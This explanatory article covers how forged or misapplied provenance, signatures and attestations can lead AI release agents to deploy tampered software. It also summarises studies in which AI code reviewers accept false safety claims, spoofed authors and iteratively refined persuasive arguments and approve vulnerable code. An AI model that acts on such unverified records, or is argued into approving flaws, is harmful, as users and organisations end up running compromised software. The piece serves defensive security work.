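# Forged provenance and attestations: how false records of integrity checks get tampered software deployed by AI agents

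## What do checksums, signatures, manifests and attestations prove?

In software, provenance is a record of where, how and from what source someone built a file. It accompanies the file, along with reports of the checks the file has passed, and organisations often rely on these records when they release or install a program. A forged record may contain an invented result, or a real result that belongs to different files. Anyone who believes it may skip their own checks and install something an attacker has altered. Security engineers worked on this problem long before AI agents published software, and they designed most of the defences for human users and ordinary programs.

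### From source code to deployment

Suppose a small team writes a program that displays tide tables and keeps its source code in a shared repository. To release version 2.4.1, the team starts its pipeline, the automated system that builds, tests and publishes software (often called CI, for continuous integration). The pipeline turns the source into an artifact, here a single compressed file. An artifact is any file or bundle that someone releases or deploys, such as a set of AI model weights or a container image, which packs a program together with what it needs to run. The pipeline uploads the file to a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python packages or npm for JavaScript, and other servers copy it from there. Days later, a harbour company's deployment system downloads the file and runs it.

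People used to make the decisions along this route. Someone on the team read the test results and approved the release, and someone at the harbour company chose the version and approved the deployment. A release agent, an AI agent with the power to publish or deploy artifacts, can do either job. It reads the test report and the artifact's accompanying files, then issues the command. Other people and programs wrote most of that material, so the agent has to decide how much to trust it.

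An attacker can change the source, take over the pipeline, steal the team's registry credentials, or replace the file on a server that distributes it. No single safeguard stops all of these.

### Digests and checksums

A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from an artifact's bytes. SHA-256, a common choice, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. Any change to the file changes the digest.

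*Hash Functions*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two kinds of attack. An attacker who wants a bad file to match the digest of the team's good one needs a "second preimage". An attacker who prepares both files, shows the harmless one to a reviewer and ships the other needs only a "collision", meaning any two inputs that share a digest. Collisions are easier to find because the attacker chooses both inputs. For SHA-256, NIST puts the strength against collisions at 128 bits, or roughly 2^128 attempts. The strength against second preimages is 256 − L(M) bits, where L(M) is the base-2 logarithm of the file's length in 512-bit blocks. A one-gibibyte file has 2^24 blocks, which leaves 232 bits. Both attacks are far beyond what is feasible. The older SHA-1 offers fewer than 80 bits against collisions, and NIST disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

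The mathematics is sound, and the weak point is where the reader gets the digest. A checksum usually means a digest that a publisher posts beside a download for users to compare. A match proves that the user's file has the same bytes as the file used to compute the digest. A mismatch exposes a damaged download or a mirror that serves an altered copy. The comparison doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the page where the digest appears, because the attacker can replace the digest with one that matches the tampered file.

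This happened to the operating system Linux Mint in February 2016. Attackers broke into the project's website and pointed the download links at a version with a backdoor, which hundreds of users downloaded, according to CNCF's *Hacked Linux Mint*. They also changed the posted checksum so the hacked images would pass, as gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised* reported. The project used MD5, a broken hash function, but a better one would not have helped, because whoever can change the link can change the checksum at the same time, as *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* pointed out.

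Attackers who replace a download do not always replace its published checksum. AhnLab's *Software Supply Chain Attack via the Official SoftwareOK Website* (2026) lists 17 malicious digests across five versions of two Windows utilities, Q-Dir and DesktopOK. The tampered installers came from the official site and ran the real program while fetching remote-control malware in the background. Their SHA-256 digests did not match the ones on the download page, so a user who compared the two would have caught the attack. The malware also arrived when installed copies updated themselves, and few people compare digests during an update.

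### Signatures and the trust root

With a digital signature, the check no longer depends on the web page. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the artifact's digest, and anyone with the public key can check the result. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. A signature therefore defeats an attacker who controls the website, the mirror or the network but lacks the private key. CNCF records that the Linux Mint attackers compromised the publishing infrastructure but not the developers' keys.

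A signature by itself, though, proves little, because anyone with a computer can generate a key and sign a file. *Santa's signatures part 1* (Moore, 2021) compares it to a Christmas card that anyone can sign as Santa Claus. The verifier must already know which key to expect. Its trust root is the set of keys or identities that it has decided in advance to believe and has obtained separately from the artifact. If the public key comes from the same hacked page as the file, the check will pass and prove as little as the Linux Mint checksum did.

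Somebody also has to carry out the check. Linux Mint signed its releases in 2016, but its download page gave no hint of this, according to *Backdoored Linux Mint*. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, says in *The Importance of Verification* that signing doesn't make the supply chain any safer if nobody verifies the signatures.

A signature that verifies against the right key doesn't prove that the key's owner signed the file or that the file is safe to run. Anyone who steals the private key can produce valid signatures. An honest signer may sign a file without knowing that it contains malicious code. The signature on an old version also remains valid after a vulnerability is found in that version.

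### Manifests

A manifest is a file that accompanies an artifact and describes it, for example by listing its parts, their versions and their digests. Anyone who can edit an unsigned manifest can write anything in it.

The simplest signed manifest is a list of checksums. Linux Mint's *Verify your ISO image* tells users to download two small files along with the system image. One lists SHA-256 digests, and the other contains a signature over that list. The user checks the signature, then compares the image's digest with the one on the list, so a single signature protects every image listed.

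Without the signature, a program can verify a checksum correctly and still install malware. AOMEI Backupper, a Windows backup tool, regularly fetched a configuration file that named an archive to download and gave its expected MD5 checksum. The program downloaded the archive, compared its checksum with the expected one and unpacked the contents. *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram, 2026) found that the program never authenticated the configuration file. An attacker who edited that file could name a malicious archive and supply the matching checksum.

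Attackers repeatedly tampered with AOMEI's configuration between April and July 2026. Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) describes how they altered the files on the company's own servers for five to ten minutes at a time, then restored the authentic versions. The encrypted connection between program and server did not prevent this, because encryption in transit protects a file only after it leaves the server. AOMEI at first blamed someone intercepting the updates in transit, according to *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026). It found traces of the intrusion only after outside researchers gave it the exact time of one of the changes.

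### Attestations

A signed list of checksums fixes which bytes belong to a release, but it has no place for statements such as "this pipeline built the file from that commit" or "the file passed this scan". An attestation does. It is a signed statement about an artifact, and it names the artifact by its digest. The most widely used format comes from in-toto, an open-source framework for securing software supply chains. An invented statement about the tide program, with the long values shortened, could look like this:

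```json
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "tide-reader-2.4.1.tar.gz",
      "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c...e07a" }
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "https://example.com/build-record/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "builder": "tide-team release pipeline",
    "source": "tide-team/tide-reader",
    "commit": "41d8...b3f0"
  }
}
```

An attestation's subject identifies the artifact, and its predicate is what the signer asserts about that artifact. Software uses the predicate type to determine how to interpret the predicate, such as a build record or a vulnerability scan. Provenance is an attestation whose predicate describes where, how and from what source the artifact was built.

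Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches subjects purely by digest, and the name is optional, so renaming a hostile file to `tide-reader-2.4.1.tar.gz` does not make it match. A subject may carry digests from several hash functions, and a match on any one of them is enough. If a statement lists an MD5 digest beside the SHA-256 one and the verifier accepts both, the check is only as strong as MD5, so the specification requires the two sides to agree on acceptable algorithms.

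So far this is only text. The signature sits in an envelope around it, which JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* lays out in this form:

```json
{
  "payload": "<the statement above, in Base64>",
  "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
  "signatures": [
    { "keyid": "tide-release-key", "sig": "<signature, in Base64>" }
  ]
}
```

Base64 encodes arbitrary bytes as plain characters and does not conceal them. The signature covers both the payload and its type. According to the documentation of *package dsse*, a software library for this envelope, the signer joins a fixed prefix, the length of the type, the type, the length of the payload and the payload into one string, and signs that. For a 371-byte statement, the string would begin `DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 371`, followed by the statement. The lengths show exactly where each part ends, so an attacker cannot pass off a signature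 on one kind of document as a signature on another. The key's label is not part of the signed string. A verifier can use it to find the right key in its trust root, but not as a reason to trust a key.

A valid attestation proves that the holder of a particular key made this statement about these exact bytes. Whether the statement is true depends on the signer. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns users against treating an attestation as proof that a package is trustworthy. According to PyPI, an attestation establishes that someone had access to a certain identity while the package was being built. Users still have to decide whether they trust that identity. Attestations also let software flag changes, such as when ten releases of a package came from one repository and the eleventh comes from another or has no attestation.

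### Sigstore and the transparency log

Long-lived private keys cause trouble of their own. Developers lose them or let them leak, and users struggle to find the right public key. Sigstore replaces the lasting key with a lasting identity, such as an email address or a named pipeline in a named repository. Signing goes as follows:

1. The signing program creates a fresh pair of keys in memory.
2. It obtains an identity token from a provider such as Google or GitHub through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm to another who is logged in or which pipeline is running.
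3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the public key to the identity for a short time.
4. The program signs the artifact and discards the private key.
5. It records the artifact's digest, the signature and the certificate in Rekor, a transparency log.

A transparency log is a public, append-only record of signatures in which outsiders can detect later changes. Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs until one remains at the top. Changing any old entry changes the top digest, which Rekor periodically signs with a timestamp. The log also makes short-lived certificates workable. A certificate may have expired long before the harbour company downloads the tide program, but the log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

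To verify a signature, a program checks it with the public key in the certificate, confirms that Sigstore's authority issued the certificate and that the log contains the entry, and compares the identity in the certificate with the one it expects. The trust root consists of Fulcio's root certificate and Rekor's public key, which Sigstore distributes through a separate update system. Five keyholders from different companies and academic institutions guard the trust root, according to Sigstore's *Security model*.

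The verifier has to supply the signer's expected identity. The commands in Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* take the signer's name and identity provider as inputs. Sigstore advises projects to publish these somewhere that only trusted people can update, and suggests the README. The copy in the project's own repository may meet that condition, but the copy inside the downloaded package does not, since whoever replaced the package could have rewritten the README too. A release agent therefore has no trust root if it looks up the expected signer in the files it is checking.

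A log also provides evidence after an attack. An attacker who steals a developer's login can obtain a valid certificate and sign malware with it, but doing so leaves a permanent public entry. If AOMEI's program had refused any archive without such an entry, the attackers could not have hidden the attack by restoring the original files. But identity owners have to check the log for misuse themselves, because Fulcio does not. An agent that deploys a new release within minutes may well do so before anyone has checked the log.

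### Trusted publishing

Signing an artifact and uploading it to a registry are separate steps, and uploading requires permission. Pipelines traditionally stored a long-lived token for uploads, which a thief could use until its owner noticed. With trusted publishing, the registry instead accepts uploads from a named pipeline, which it identifies by short-lived tokens. On PyPI, a project's owners first register the pipeline they trust. When that pipeline runs, it presents an OIDC token identifying its repository and workflow. PyPI checks these against the registration and, if they match, returns an upload token that expires after 15 minutes.

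PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023. npm followed in July 2025 and added automatic provenance, as announced in GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). The abstract of a EuroPython talk, *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026), also lists crates.io and RubyGems as adopters. The name can mislead, because the trust is between the registry and the pipeline. Woodruff writes in *You shouldn't trust trusted publishing* that it "is not, and cannot be, a signal for package trust or quality". Trusted publishing removes the stored password that a thief could take, but it does not stop someone who can make the approved pipeline run hostile code.

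### A claim and a signature

Suppose the tide program also comes with a release report containing the line `integrity verified: true`. A careful engineer might have written it after an hour of work, or an attacker might have typed it while replacing the package. The line would be identical in both cases, so no calculation on it could distinguish them.

When a file comes with a signature over its digest, the harbour company can run the checks itself. It computes the digest of the file it holds, compares that with the digest in the signed statement, and checks the signature against a key or identity from its own trust root. If an attacker without the key has changed a single byte of the file or the statement, one of those steps fails.

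Someone could also include the artifact's digest in the report and sign it. The company could then establish who made the claim and about which bytes, but it would still be taking the signer's word that a check took place. A release agent that only reads these files sees the same `true` in each, and the difference appears only when the agent, or a program acting for it, runs the calculation.

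## How can a false record of past checks get a tampered artifact deployed?

Suppose an online shop asks a release agent to deploy a new version of its billing service, which charges customers' cards. The service is a container image in the company's private registry, under the tag `billing:3.8`. A tag is a readable label for an image, and anyone with upload rights can usually move it to a different image. The request comes with a record of three past checks: the security team scanned the image, the pipeline hashed it, and a manager approved it. But an attacker has replaced the team's image in the registry with a version that copies card numbers to an outside server.

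The company allows nothing into production without a scan, a digest comparison and an approval. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It reads the request and notes the tag.
2. It looks up the company's release rule.
3. It opens the record and finds an entry for each condition.
4. It marks all three conditions as met.
5. It issues the deployment command, and the production servers fetch the image and start it.

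At step 4, the agent reads the record instead of checking the image. Until then, it has handled only text about the image. It could have fetched the image, computed the digest and run the scanner again. Instead, the servers are the first to handle the image itself, and they run whatever they fetch. The "hashed" entry is also weak evidence, because it doesn't show that anyone compared the digest with a trusted value.

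Relying on somebody else's check can be reasonable. SLSA, an industry specification for supply-chain security, defines a verification summary for this purpose. In it, a named verifier attests that an artifact passed a named policy, so that others need not repeat the work. SLSA still requires the reader to check the signature against its trust root and compare the digests. The agent did neither, and may not have been able to. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) argue in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, a position paper, that release claims about AI models are rarely bound to the artifacts they describe, though the paper gives no count.

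The failure can take six forms. In forms 1 to 5, the attacker must also get the wrong image to where the servers will fetch it.

### Form 1: an unsigned claim

The three entries are unsigned plain text in a ticket. The attacker needs write access to something the agent reads, such as the ticket, a release note or a manifest inside the image, but doesn't need a signing key or access to the pipeline.

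How well a false record works depends on where the agent looks for confirmation. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested the opposite deception, a false warning meant to make an agent abandon a legitimate task. When the messages carried truthful labels of their origin, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash abandoned 0%, 27% and 0% of tasks. With forged labels the figures were 0%, 20% and 7%, so the forgery made little difference. In the traces the researchers inspected, the agents had compared the warning with the authoritative record. When the attacker could alter that record, the figures rose to 100%, 93% and 93%, and stopping was the right response to what the record contained. A false assurance may well be harder to resist than a false warning, because it gives the agent no reason to stop and check.

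### Form 2: a valid signature from a party nobody decided to trust

The false record can be an attestation that names the tampered image's digest and is properly signed with the attacker's own key. When the agent runs a verification tool, the signature is valid. The attack requires only a key pair and an agent with no trust root, meaning no set of trusted keys or authorities to check the signing key against.

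The signer's name inside the attestation doesn't prove who signed it, because the attacker wrote that too. Under SLSA, readers should therefore accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier. For example, they may accept GitHub's key for the verifier "GitHub Actions" but not for "Google Cloud Deploy".

An attacker can also obtain a signature from the build service the company uses, if that service is public. The attacker copies the billing source code into their own repository, adds the malicious code and builds it on the same service. The service then signs provenance that truthfully names the attacker's repository. A company that accepts anything the service has signed would accept malicious builds from any of the service's customers. SLSA lists this attack as building from an unofficial fork, and whoever reads the provenance can catch it by comparing the source location with the expected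 one.

### Form 3: a true attestation of something else

In a replay, the attacker presents a genuine attestation where it does not apply. *RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), which proposes a protocol for deciding whether an AI agent has done the work it was hired for, calls this the subtlest kind of forged evidence because the attacker doesn't have to break any cryptography.

The simplest replay uses an old record. The security team scanned version 3.7 of the billing service in June and signed the result, and the attacker puts that attestation beside the tampered 3.8. The signature is valid, the signer is trusted and the statement is true of version 3.7. The attacker needs only a copy of the attestation, and attestations are often public. An agent that reads only "billing service, scan passed" will miss the version mismatch, which comparing digests would reveal.

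Comparing digests doesn't detect a replay that reuses both an old image and its record. The attacker might point the tag `billing:3.8` back at version 3.5, which has a known vulnerability, and supply the genuine attestation for 3.5. The digests match because nobody has altered the old image, but the attacker knows how to exploit it. The image's age may not be obvious either, since the time of verification is an optional field in SLSA's verification summary.

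SLSA describes another case in which the digests match. An attacker uploads a malicious package under a name of their own and gets a valid verification summary for it. The summary shows only that the package met the verifier's policy, which may cover how the package was built but not what it does. The attacker then replaces the victim's package and summary with this pair. The summary has a trusted signer and matches the package's bytes, but its resource field names the attacker's package instead of the one the victim requested. The attacker needs a place to publish legitimately and enough control of the registry, or of the route to it, to make the swap.

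A digest ties a record to some bytes, but the reader must also confirm that these are the bytes it asked for. *H-CRSPV* (2026), which describes a verification scheme for language model releases, tested one attack that reused evidence from a previous release and another that used evidence belonging to a different program or artifact. The scheme binds evidence to both the release and the object, and all four replicas of the system rejected both attacks.

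### Form 4: a missing attestation treated as a pass

The company's rule requires a scan, but the record contains no scan attestation. If the agent checks only for a failed scan, it finds none and carries on. A gate is a program outside the agent that admits or refuses artifacts by fixed rules. It will also let the artifact through if its designers let it fail open, which means admitting artifacts when evidence is missing.

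An attacker can succeed without forging anything, by deleting the attestation or uploading an image that never had one. In one of SLSA's examples, the attacker replaces a package with a malicious one and removes the existing provenance. But an attestation can also be missing for innocent reasons, such as a registry outage or a release that dates from before the team began signing. A gate that blocks every such case will stop legitimate releases, which tempts people to make it lenient. Tan and colleagues propose that the gate instead quarantine any artifact with insufficient evidence until someone has looked at it.

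A check can also pass a false claim when the evidence file is empty. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes a program Hill wrote to recompute published figures from their underlying files. An outside engineer gave it a false figure and an empty file with its correct digest. The program had nothing to recompute, so it found no discrepancy and reported a pass. Hill calls this a "vacuous pass" and points to a similar 2022 flaw in cosign, Sigstore's signing tool.

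### Form 5: an artifact swapped after the check

On Monday the security team fetches `billing:3.8`, scans it and finds nothing wrong. The manager approves "billing:3.8". That evening the attacker uploads a different image and moves the `billing:3.8` tag to it. On Tuesday the agent deploys `billing:3.8` and gets the attacker's image, even though every entry in the record is true of Monday's image.

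Here the attacker replaces the artifact after the check and leaves the record in place, whereas in form 3 the attacker moves a record to an artifact it doesn't describe. The attacker needs upload rights to the registry and has to make the swap before deployment, but doesn't need a signing key.

An agent that does its own checking can still deploy a tampered image. It fetches the image by its tag, computes the digest, verifies the attestation and then tells the servers to run `billing:3.8`. The servers look up the tag again and may get a different image. A server that starts a week later may look it up once more. Naming the digest in both the approval and the deployment command prevents this. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* similarly recommends pinning a build's dependencies by digest instead of by version number.

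An attacker may also swap a part that no signature covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) evaluated a common arrangement in which developers sign the model weights, container image or packaged program but not the templates and metadata files around them. People often change those files after signing, and an attacker can do the same. For the billing service, the image could match its attestation while an altered configuration file sends the payment data elsewhere. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would block the paper's attack, but the paper reports that open model hubs rarely do this.

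### Form 6: a true attestation from a compromised pipeline

This time the attestation names the exact digest of the image on the servers, and the company's own pipeline built the image and signed the attestation. But the attacker controls the pipeline or something it uses.

SLSA gives an example in which builds run one after another on the same machine. A malicious build replaces a tool, and the next, legitimate build uses the replacement. An attacker who can write to the build cache, where a pipeline keeps finished pieces to save time, can also put a malicious piece there that a later build will include. In both cases the provenance names the right repository and builder. The digest also matches, because the pipeline computed it after the tampering.

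The attacker needs access to a build machine, a cache, the source code or a credential that can start the pipeline. This access is usually harder to get than write access to a ticket, but it lets the attacker defeat the checks that expose the other five forms. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, for example, attackers altered the build platform so that it inserted malicious code into each build. If a verifier makes the decision instead, the attacker can target the verifier, and SLSA warns that a verification summary gives no protection if the verifier is compromised.

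### When signed links do not form a chain

A company that wants a signed record of every step between its source code and its servers can use in-toto. *SoK* (2024), a survey of supply-chain defences, explains that everyone who carries out a step signs a statement, called a link, of what they did and which artifacts were involved. A verifier then compares the links with a layout, which describes the intended steps.

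Such a collection of records can look complete and still prove nothing about the image in production. The billing service's records might look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

| Step | Who signed | Name in the record | Digest in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Pipeline | `billing:3.8` | `a41c...` |
| Scan | Security team | `billing:3.8` | `77e0...` |
| Approval | Manager | `billing:3.8` | none |

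The servers are running an image whose digest is `c95b...`. The security team fetched the tag shortly before the pipeline uploaded its final build, so it scanned an earlier attempt. The manager approved the image only by name, and the attacker later moved the tag. All three signatures are valid and come from signers the company trusts. Each statement is true of the image its signer had in mind, but none of the statements is about `c95b...`.

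A signature protects the contents of one statement but doesn't establish that two statements are about the same artifact. Here the only link between them is a label that the attacker can move. A program that matches the records by name would report a complete chain, while one that matches them by digest would find that neither the scanned image nor the image on the servers is the one that was built.

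In a true provenance chain, the output digest of each step is an input digest of the next. *Enabling Security-Oriented Orchestration of Microservices* (2021) proposes a stricter version, in which each tool in the pipeline issues a report containing the hash of its output and the hashes of the reports that came with its inputs. If someone replaces an early report, its hash changes and the later reports no longer match it. A verifier can trace the finished service back to the source code that entered the first step. According to the paper, checking the whole structure may cost cloud providers too much, so it suggests letting customers choose which operations to validate. Customers would then have to trust the steps that go unchecked.

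Even a fully joined chain depends on the people and machines that sign it. If the pipeline in form 6 signs one of the links, every digest will still match.

### Forged evidence in the RAILS protocol

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan designed RAILS for payments between agents, but the problem is close to the release agent's: a program must act on evidence that other parties supplied. RAILS sorts evidence into six classes:

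- an unverified report by the agent that did the work;
- a statement signed by that agent;
- a statement signed by a third-party witness;
- a signed receipt from an outside system with no stake in the result;
- an attestation from specially protected hardware or a similarly secured machine;
- a cryptographic proof that a computation was correct.

The order runs from weakest to strongest, except that neither the witness nor the receipt ranks above the other. The parties agree in advance on a minimum class, called the floor, and RAILS releases no money on evidence below it.

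Evidence relayed through several steps is classified by its least reliable step. Suppose the security team's signed scan report reaches the release agent only as a line that another agent typed into the ticket. The line counts as an unverified report, however good the original was, so the release agent would have to consult the signed report itself.

The authors divide attacks on this arrangement into three families. One family, FORGE-UP, makes evidence appear to belong to a higher class than it does. The attacker may fake a receipt from an outside service, falsify a hardware attestation, or replay a genuine record in the wrong context. The first two are form 1 or form 2, depending on whether the fake carries a signature, and replay is form 3. RAILS counters replay by binding each signature to the hash of its task, so evidence from one job fails the check in another.

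LAUNDER-BASIS involves a dishonest verifier. In the billing case, the manager might sign a statement that she had read the attested scan report when she had read only the ticket. The attacker needs the approver's cooperation or, if the approver is an AI model, a way to manipulate it. As in form 6, a trusted party signs, but here the statement itself is false. The paper concedes that a single act of collusion can go undetected, and it relies on rotating verifiers and auditing samples to reveal a pattern.

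In DOWNGRADE-FLOOR, an attacker weakens the release policy before anyone collects evidence. An attacker who can edit the billing service's policy could add a key to the list of trusted signers, or make the scan optional so that an artifact with no scan attestation still meets the policy. SLSA describes the same attack as tampering with recorded expectations and recommends that a second person review any change to them.

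In about 1.1 million simulated FORGE-UP attempts, RAILS never released a payment on evidence classed below the floor. This is little evidence of how often a forgery would succeed in practice, because the simulation assigned each attacker a level of sophistication and set the share of forgeries caught to fall as that level rose. The test shows that RAILS follows the classes it has assigned, which is useful only if those classes are correct.

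In Form 5, the attacker changes the image after the last check. This form falls outside all three families because the evidence is genuine, the verifier reports its result accurately, and the rule is as strict as the company intended.

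## Do AI reviewers believe a claim that code has already been checked?

In the billing example, the release agent accepted a record of past checks without testing it. Researchers have measured something similar in AI code review, where a language model reads code and decides whether it has a security flaw. The code usually comes with other text, such as comments, an author's name or the results of earlier scans. Researchers can change only this text and see whether the model's verdict changes.

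A code reviewer is better placed than a release agent to catch a false claim, because it has the code and can often disprove the claim by reading a few lines.

### True and false notes about the same code

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested eleven model configurations from four vendors in 16,572 audits. The code came from PrimeVul, a public collection of real flaws in C and C++ programs, which pairs each vulnerable function with its patched version. Liu and Gao also wrote a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, and showed the models its notes. Some notes were assurances that a safety check protects a particular operation, and others were alarms that such a check was missing.

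For some audits, the researchers falsified the notes. For a vulnerable function, they claimed that the missing check was present and cited a line number. In one case, that line contained only `return -1;`. For a patched function, they claimed that the new check was missing. A model could disprove either claim by reading the function. Each model also audited the same functions with true notes about the same operations, so the researchers could separate the effect of false notes from the effect of having notes at all.

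False assurances lowered the vulnerability detection rates of glm-5.2 and kimi-k3 by 19 percentage points each, compared with true notes. The drop was 14 points for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max, both from mid-2026. False alarms did not significantly lower the accuracy of any configuration. They helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79% of patched functions with false alarms and 67% with true notes. After reading that a check was missing, the model tended to look for the check and find it.

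Detection rates can hide the effect, because a model that flags almost every function will catch most flaws whatever the notes contain. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

- assurance shift = P(SAFE | false assurance) − P(SAFE | true notes), on vulnerable functions
- alarm shift = P(VULNERABLE | false alarm) − P(VULNERABLE | true notes), on patched functions
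- asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

P(SAFE | false assurance) is the share of functions that the model calls safe when given a false assurance. If a model calls 20% of vulnerable functions safe with true notes and 35% with false assurances, its assurance shift is +0.15. If it also flags 50% of patched functions with true notes and 45% with false alarms, its alarm shift is −0.05 and its asymmetry is +0.20. A model that followed both kinds of false note equally would have an asymmetry of zero.

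The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations. They then predicted a positive average for seven new models before running them. The average was +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24), and six of the seven models had a positive score. The exception, kimi-k2.6, flagged most functions whatever the notes contained.

The models also questioned alarms more often than assurances. kimi-k3 disputed the notes in 61% of its answers to false alarms, but in only 24% of its answers to false assurances. The researchers tested whether assurances are harder to disprove, since the model has to establish that a check is absent. When they asked deepseek-chat to check each claim directly, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could therefore recognise most false assurances, but it often did not check them in a normal audit.

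The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The main comparison used at most 83 vulnerable functions per model. deepseek-chat lost 11 points on those functions but only 6 on a fresh sample, and the 6-point drop could be chance. The seven new models ran with their reasoning mode off, and they might check more with it on. Of the two DeepSeek configurations that did reason, one lost 14 points on a sample of 29 functions and the other lost none.

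### Author names and earlier scan results

Liu and Gao's notes made specific claims about individual lines, but a record of past checks is often vaguer and may contain only a verdict. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested cues of this sort on eight models. For example, they told a model that an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE, or that the code's author was a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer.

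Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate for flaws in C and C++ code was 28 points lower with the SAFE label than with the VULNERABLE label. Compared with a neutral prompt, the SAFE label lowered the rate by 12 points, while a milder statement that the code had passed its pre-merge security checks lowered it by only 2. The SAFE label hardly changed GPT-5.2's detection rate, but the VULNERABLE label lowered it by 9 points. The researchers could not explain this reversal.

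In C and C++ code, the author's reputation changed the detection rates of the three commercial models by less than 5 points. The five open models' detection rates on that code were about 18 points higher, on average, when the prompt named the junior developer as the author instead of the security engineer. In Java code, the effect was larger for one commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose detection rate was about 10 points lower when the code was attributed to the junior developer.

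These cues mainly changed how often the models called code vulnerable, and none made the models much better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. When a cue raised the share of flaws a model caught, it raised the share of safe functions the model wrongly flagged by almost the same amount.

Shahriar and colleagues then placed the cues where an attacker could put them. They forged a well-known maintainer's name and email address, added a remark about the cost of false alarms, and listed scans that the code had supposedly passed. Each commercial model had caught some of the flaws earlier, and the table shows how many of those it now called safe. The last column shows the results when the model also had a detailed warning that such text might be misleading.

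| Model | Forged author | Remark on false alarms | List of passed scans | All three | All three, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 33% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 32% | 10% | 33% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% | 25% | 6% | 45% | 6% |

The paper's highest figure, 97%, comes from LLaMA 3.3, a 2024 model, and is now mainly of historical interest.

The forged list of scans is the closest of these attacks to the billing example, and it had a fairly small effect on the commercial models. Some of that effect may be noise, because the researchers retested each model on flaws it had already caught, and a few verdicts will change on any second attempt. Liu and Gao tried a similar measure on their own data and rejected it because neutral changes to the prompt flipped about as many verdicts.

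Forging the author works because Git, the system that most projects use to record changes, stores whatever name and email address the person making a change enters. A signature would expose the forgery, but Shahriar and colleagues cite earlier research in which 95.4% of users did not sign their changes. SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity*, which summarises a report in The Register, says the security company Manifold Security used the same weakness against a reviewer built on Claude. The company entered a trusted developer's name and email address, and the reviewer accepted malicious code. This demonstration shows that the attack can work but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

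### Attacks on working review pipelines

In the experiments so far, the researchers wrote each false claim in advance, but a real attacker can try again after a rejection. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested repeated attempts in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, using two tools that real projects use for review: Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and CodeRabbit (a specialised review service). They undid the fixes for 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 projects and submitted each reversal as a pull request, a proposed change with a description for reviewers. All the tests ran on private copies of the projects.

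With a neutral description, the tools rejected 29 of the 33 changes. Three of the four approvals came from a bug in CodeRabbit.

The researchers first tried blunt claims, such as that the author was an expert or that the change was correct. In 264 tests, these turned only one rejection into an approval, and CodeRabbit rejected that change in all five repeat reviews. Blunt claims could also backfire. Claude Code approved one change with a neutral description but rejected it when the description claimed a protection that the code removed. In another review, it wrote that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments".

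Next, they had a language model write a detailed argument for each change. After each rejection, the model revised the argument to answer the reviewer's objections, for up to ten rounds. The tools approved 15 of the 33 changes on the first attempt and 32 by the end. Four would have passed without an argument, so persuasion overturned 28 of 29 rejections. A round cost less than $2 on average. In one case the description included a bogus mathematical proof, and Claude Code gave the change 10 out of 10 for security.

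When the researchers repeated the reviews, Claude Code approved the same text 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%, so the approvals were not just luck. The researchers also wrote ten new descriptions for each change that had needed revision, without using the reviewer's feedback. At least one description passed for 7 of these 17 changes, but none passed all five repeat reviews. The attacker gained more from the feedback than from the number of attempts.

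CodeRabbit sometimes ran a check and still reached the wrong answer. In one review it searched the code for a function that makes user input safe to display. The attacker had put the function's name in a comment, where it does nothing. The search found the name, and CodeRabbit dropped its objection.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested how individual models responded to a flat assertion that the code did not contain a certain type of flaw. GPT-4o-mini went from detecting 97% of vulnerable files to 4%, but it is a 2024 model and the result is now mainly of historical interest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 97% to 76%. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 96% to 89%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The review tools in the main experiment used these Claude 4.5 models, so even a model that mostly withstands a flat assertion may be persuaded by an argument written for the change under review.

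### Why do studies of code comments disagree?

Not every study has found that false claims mislead AI reviewers. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) added misleading comments to 100 short programs, each with one known flaw. Some comments falsely claimed, for example, that a security team had audited and approved the code. None of the eight models tested showed a statistically significant change in how many flaws they detected. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 95% of the flaws without the comments and 94% with them, while GPT-5.2 detected 93% without them and 92% with them.

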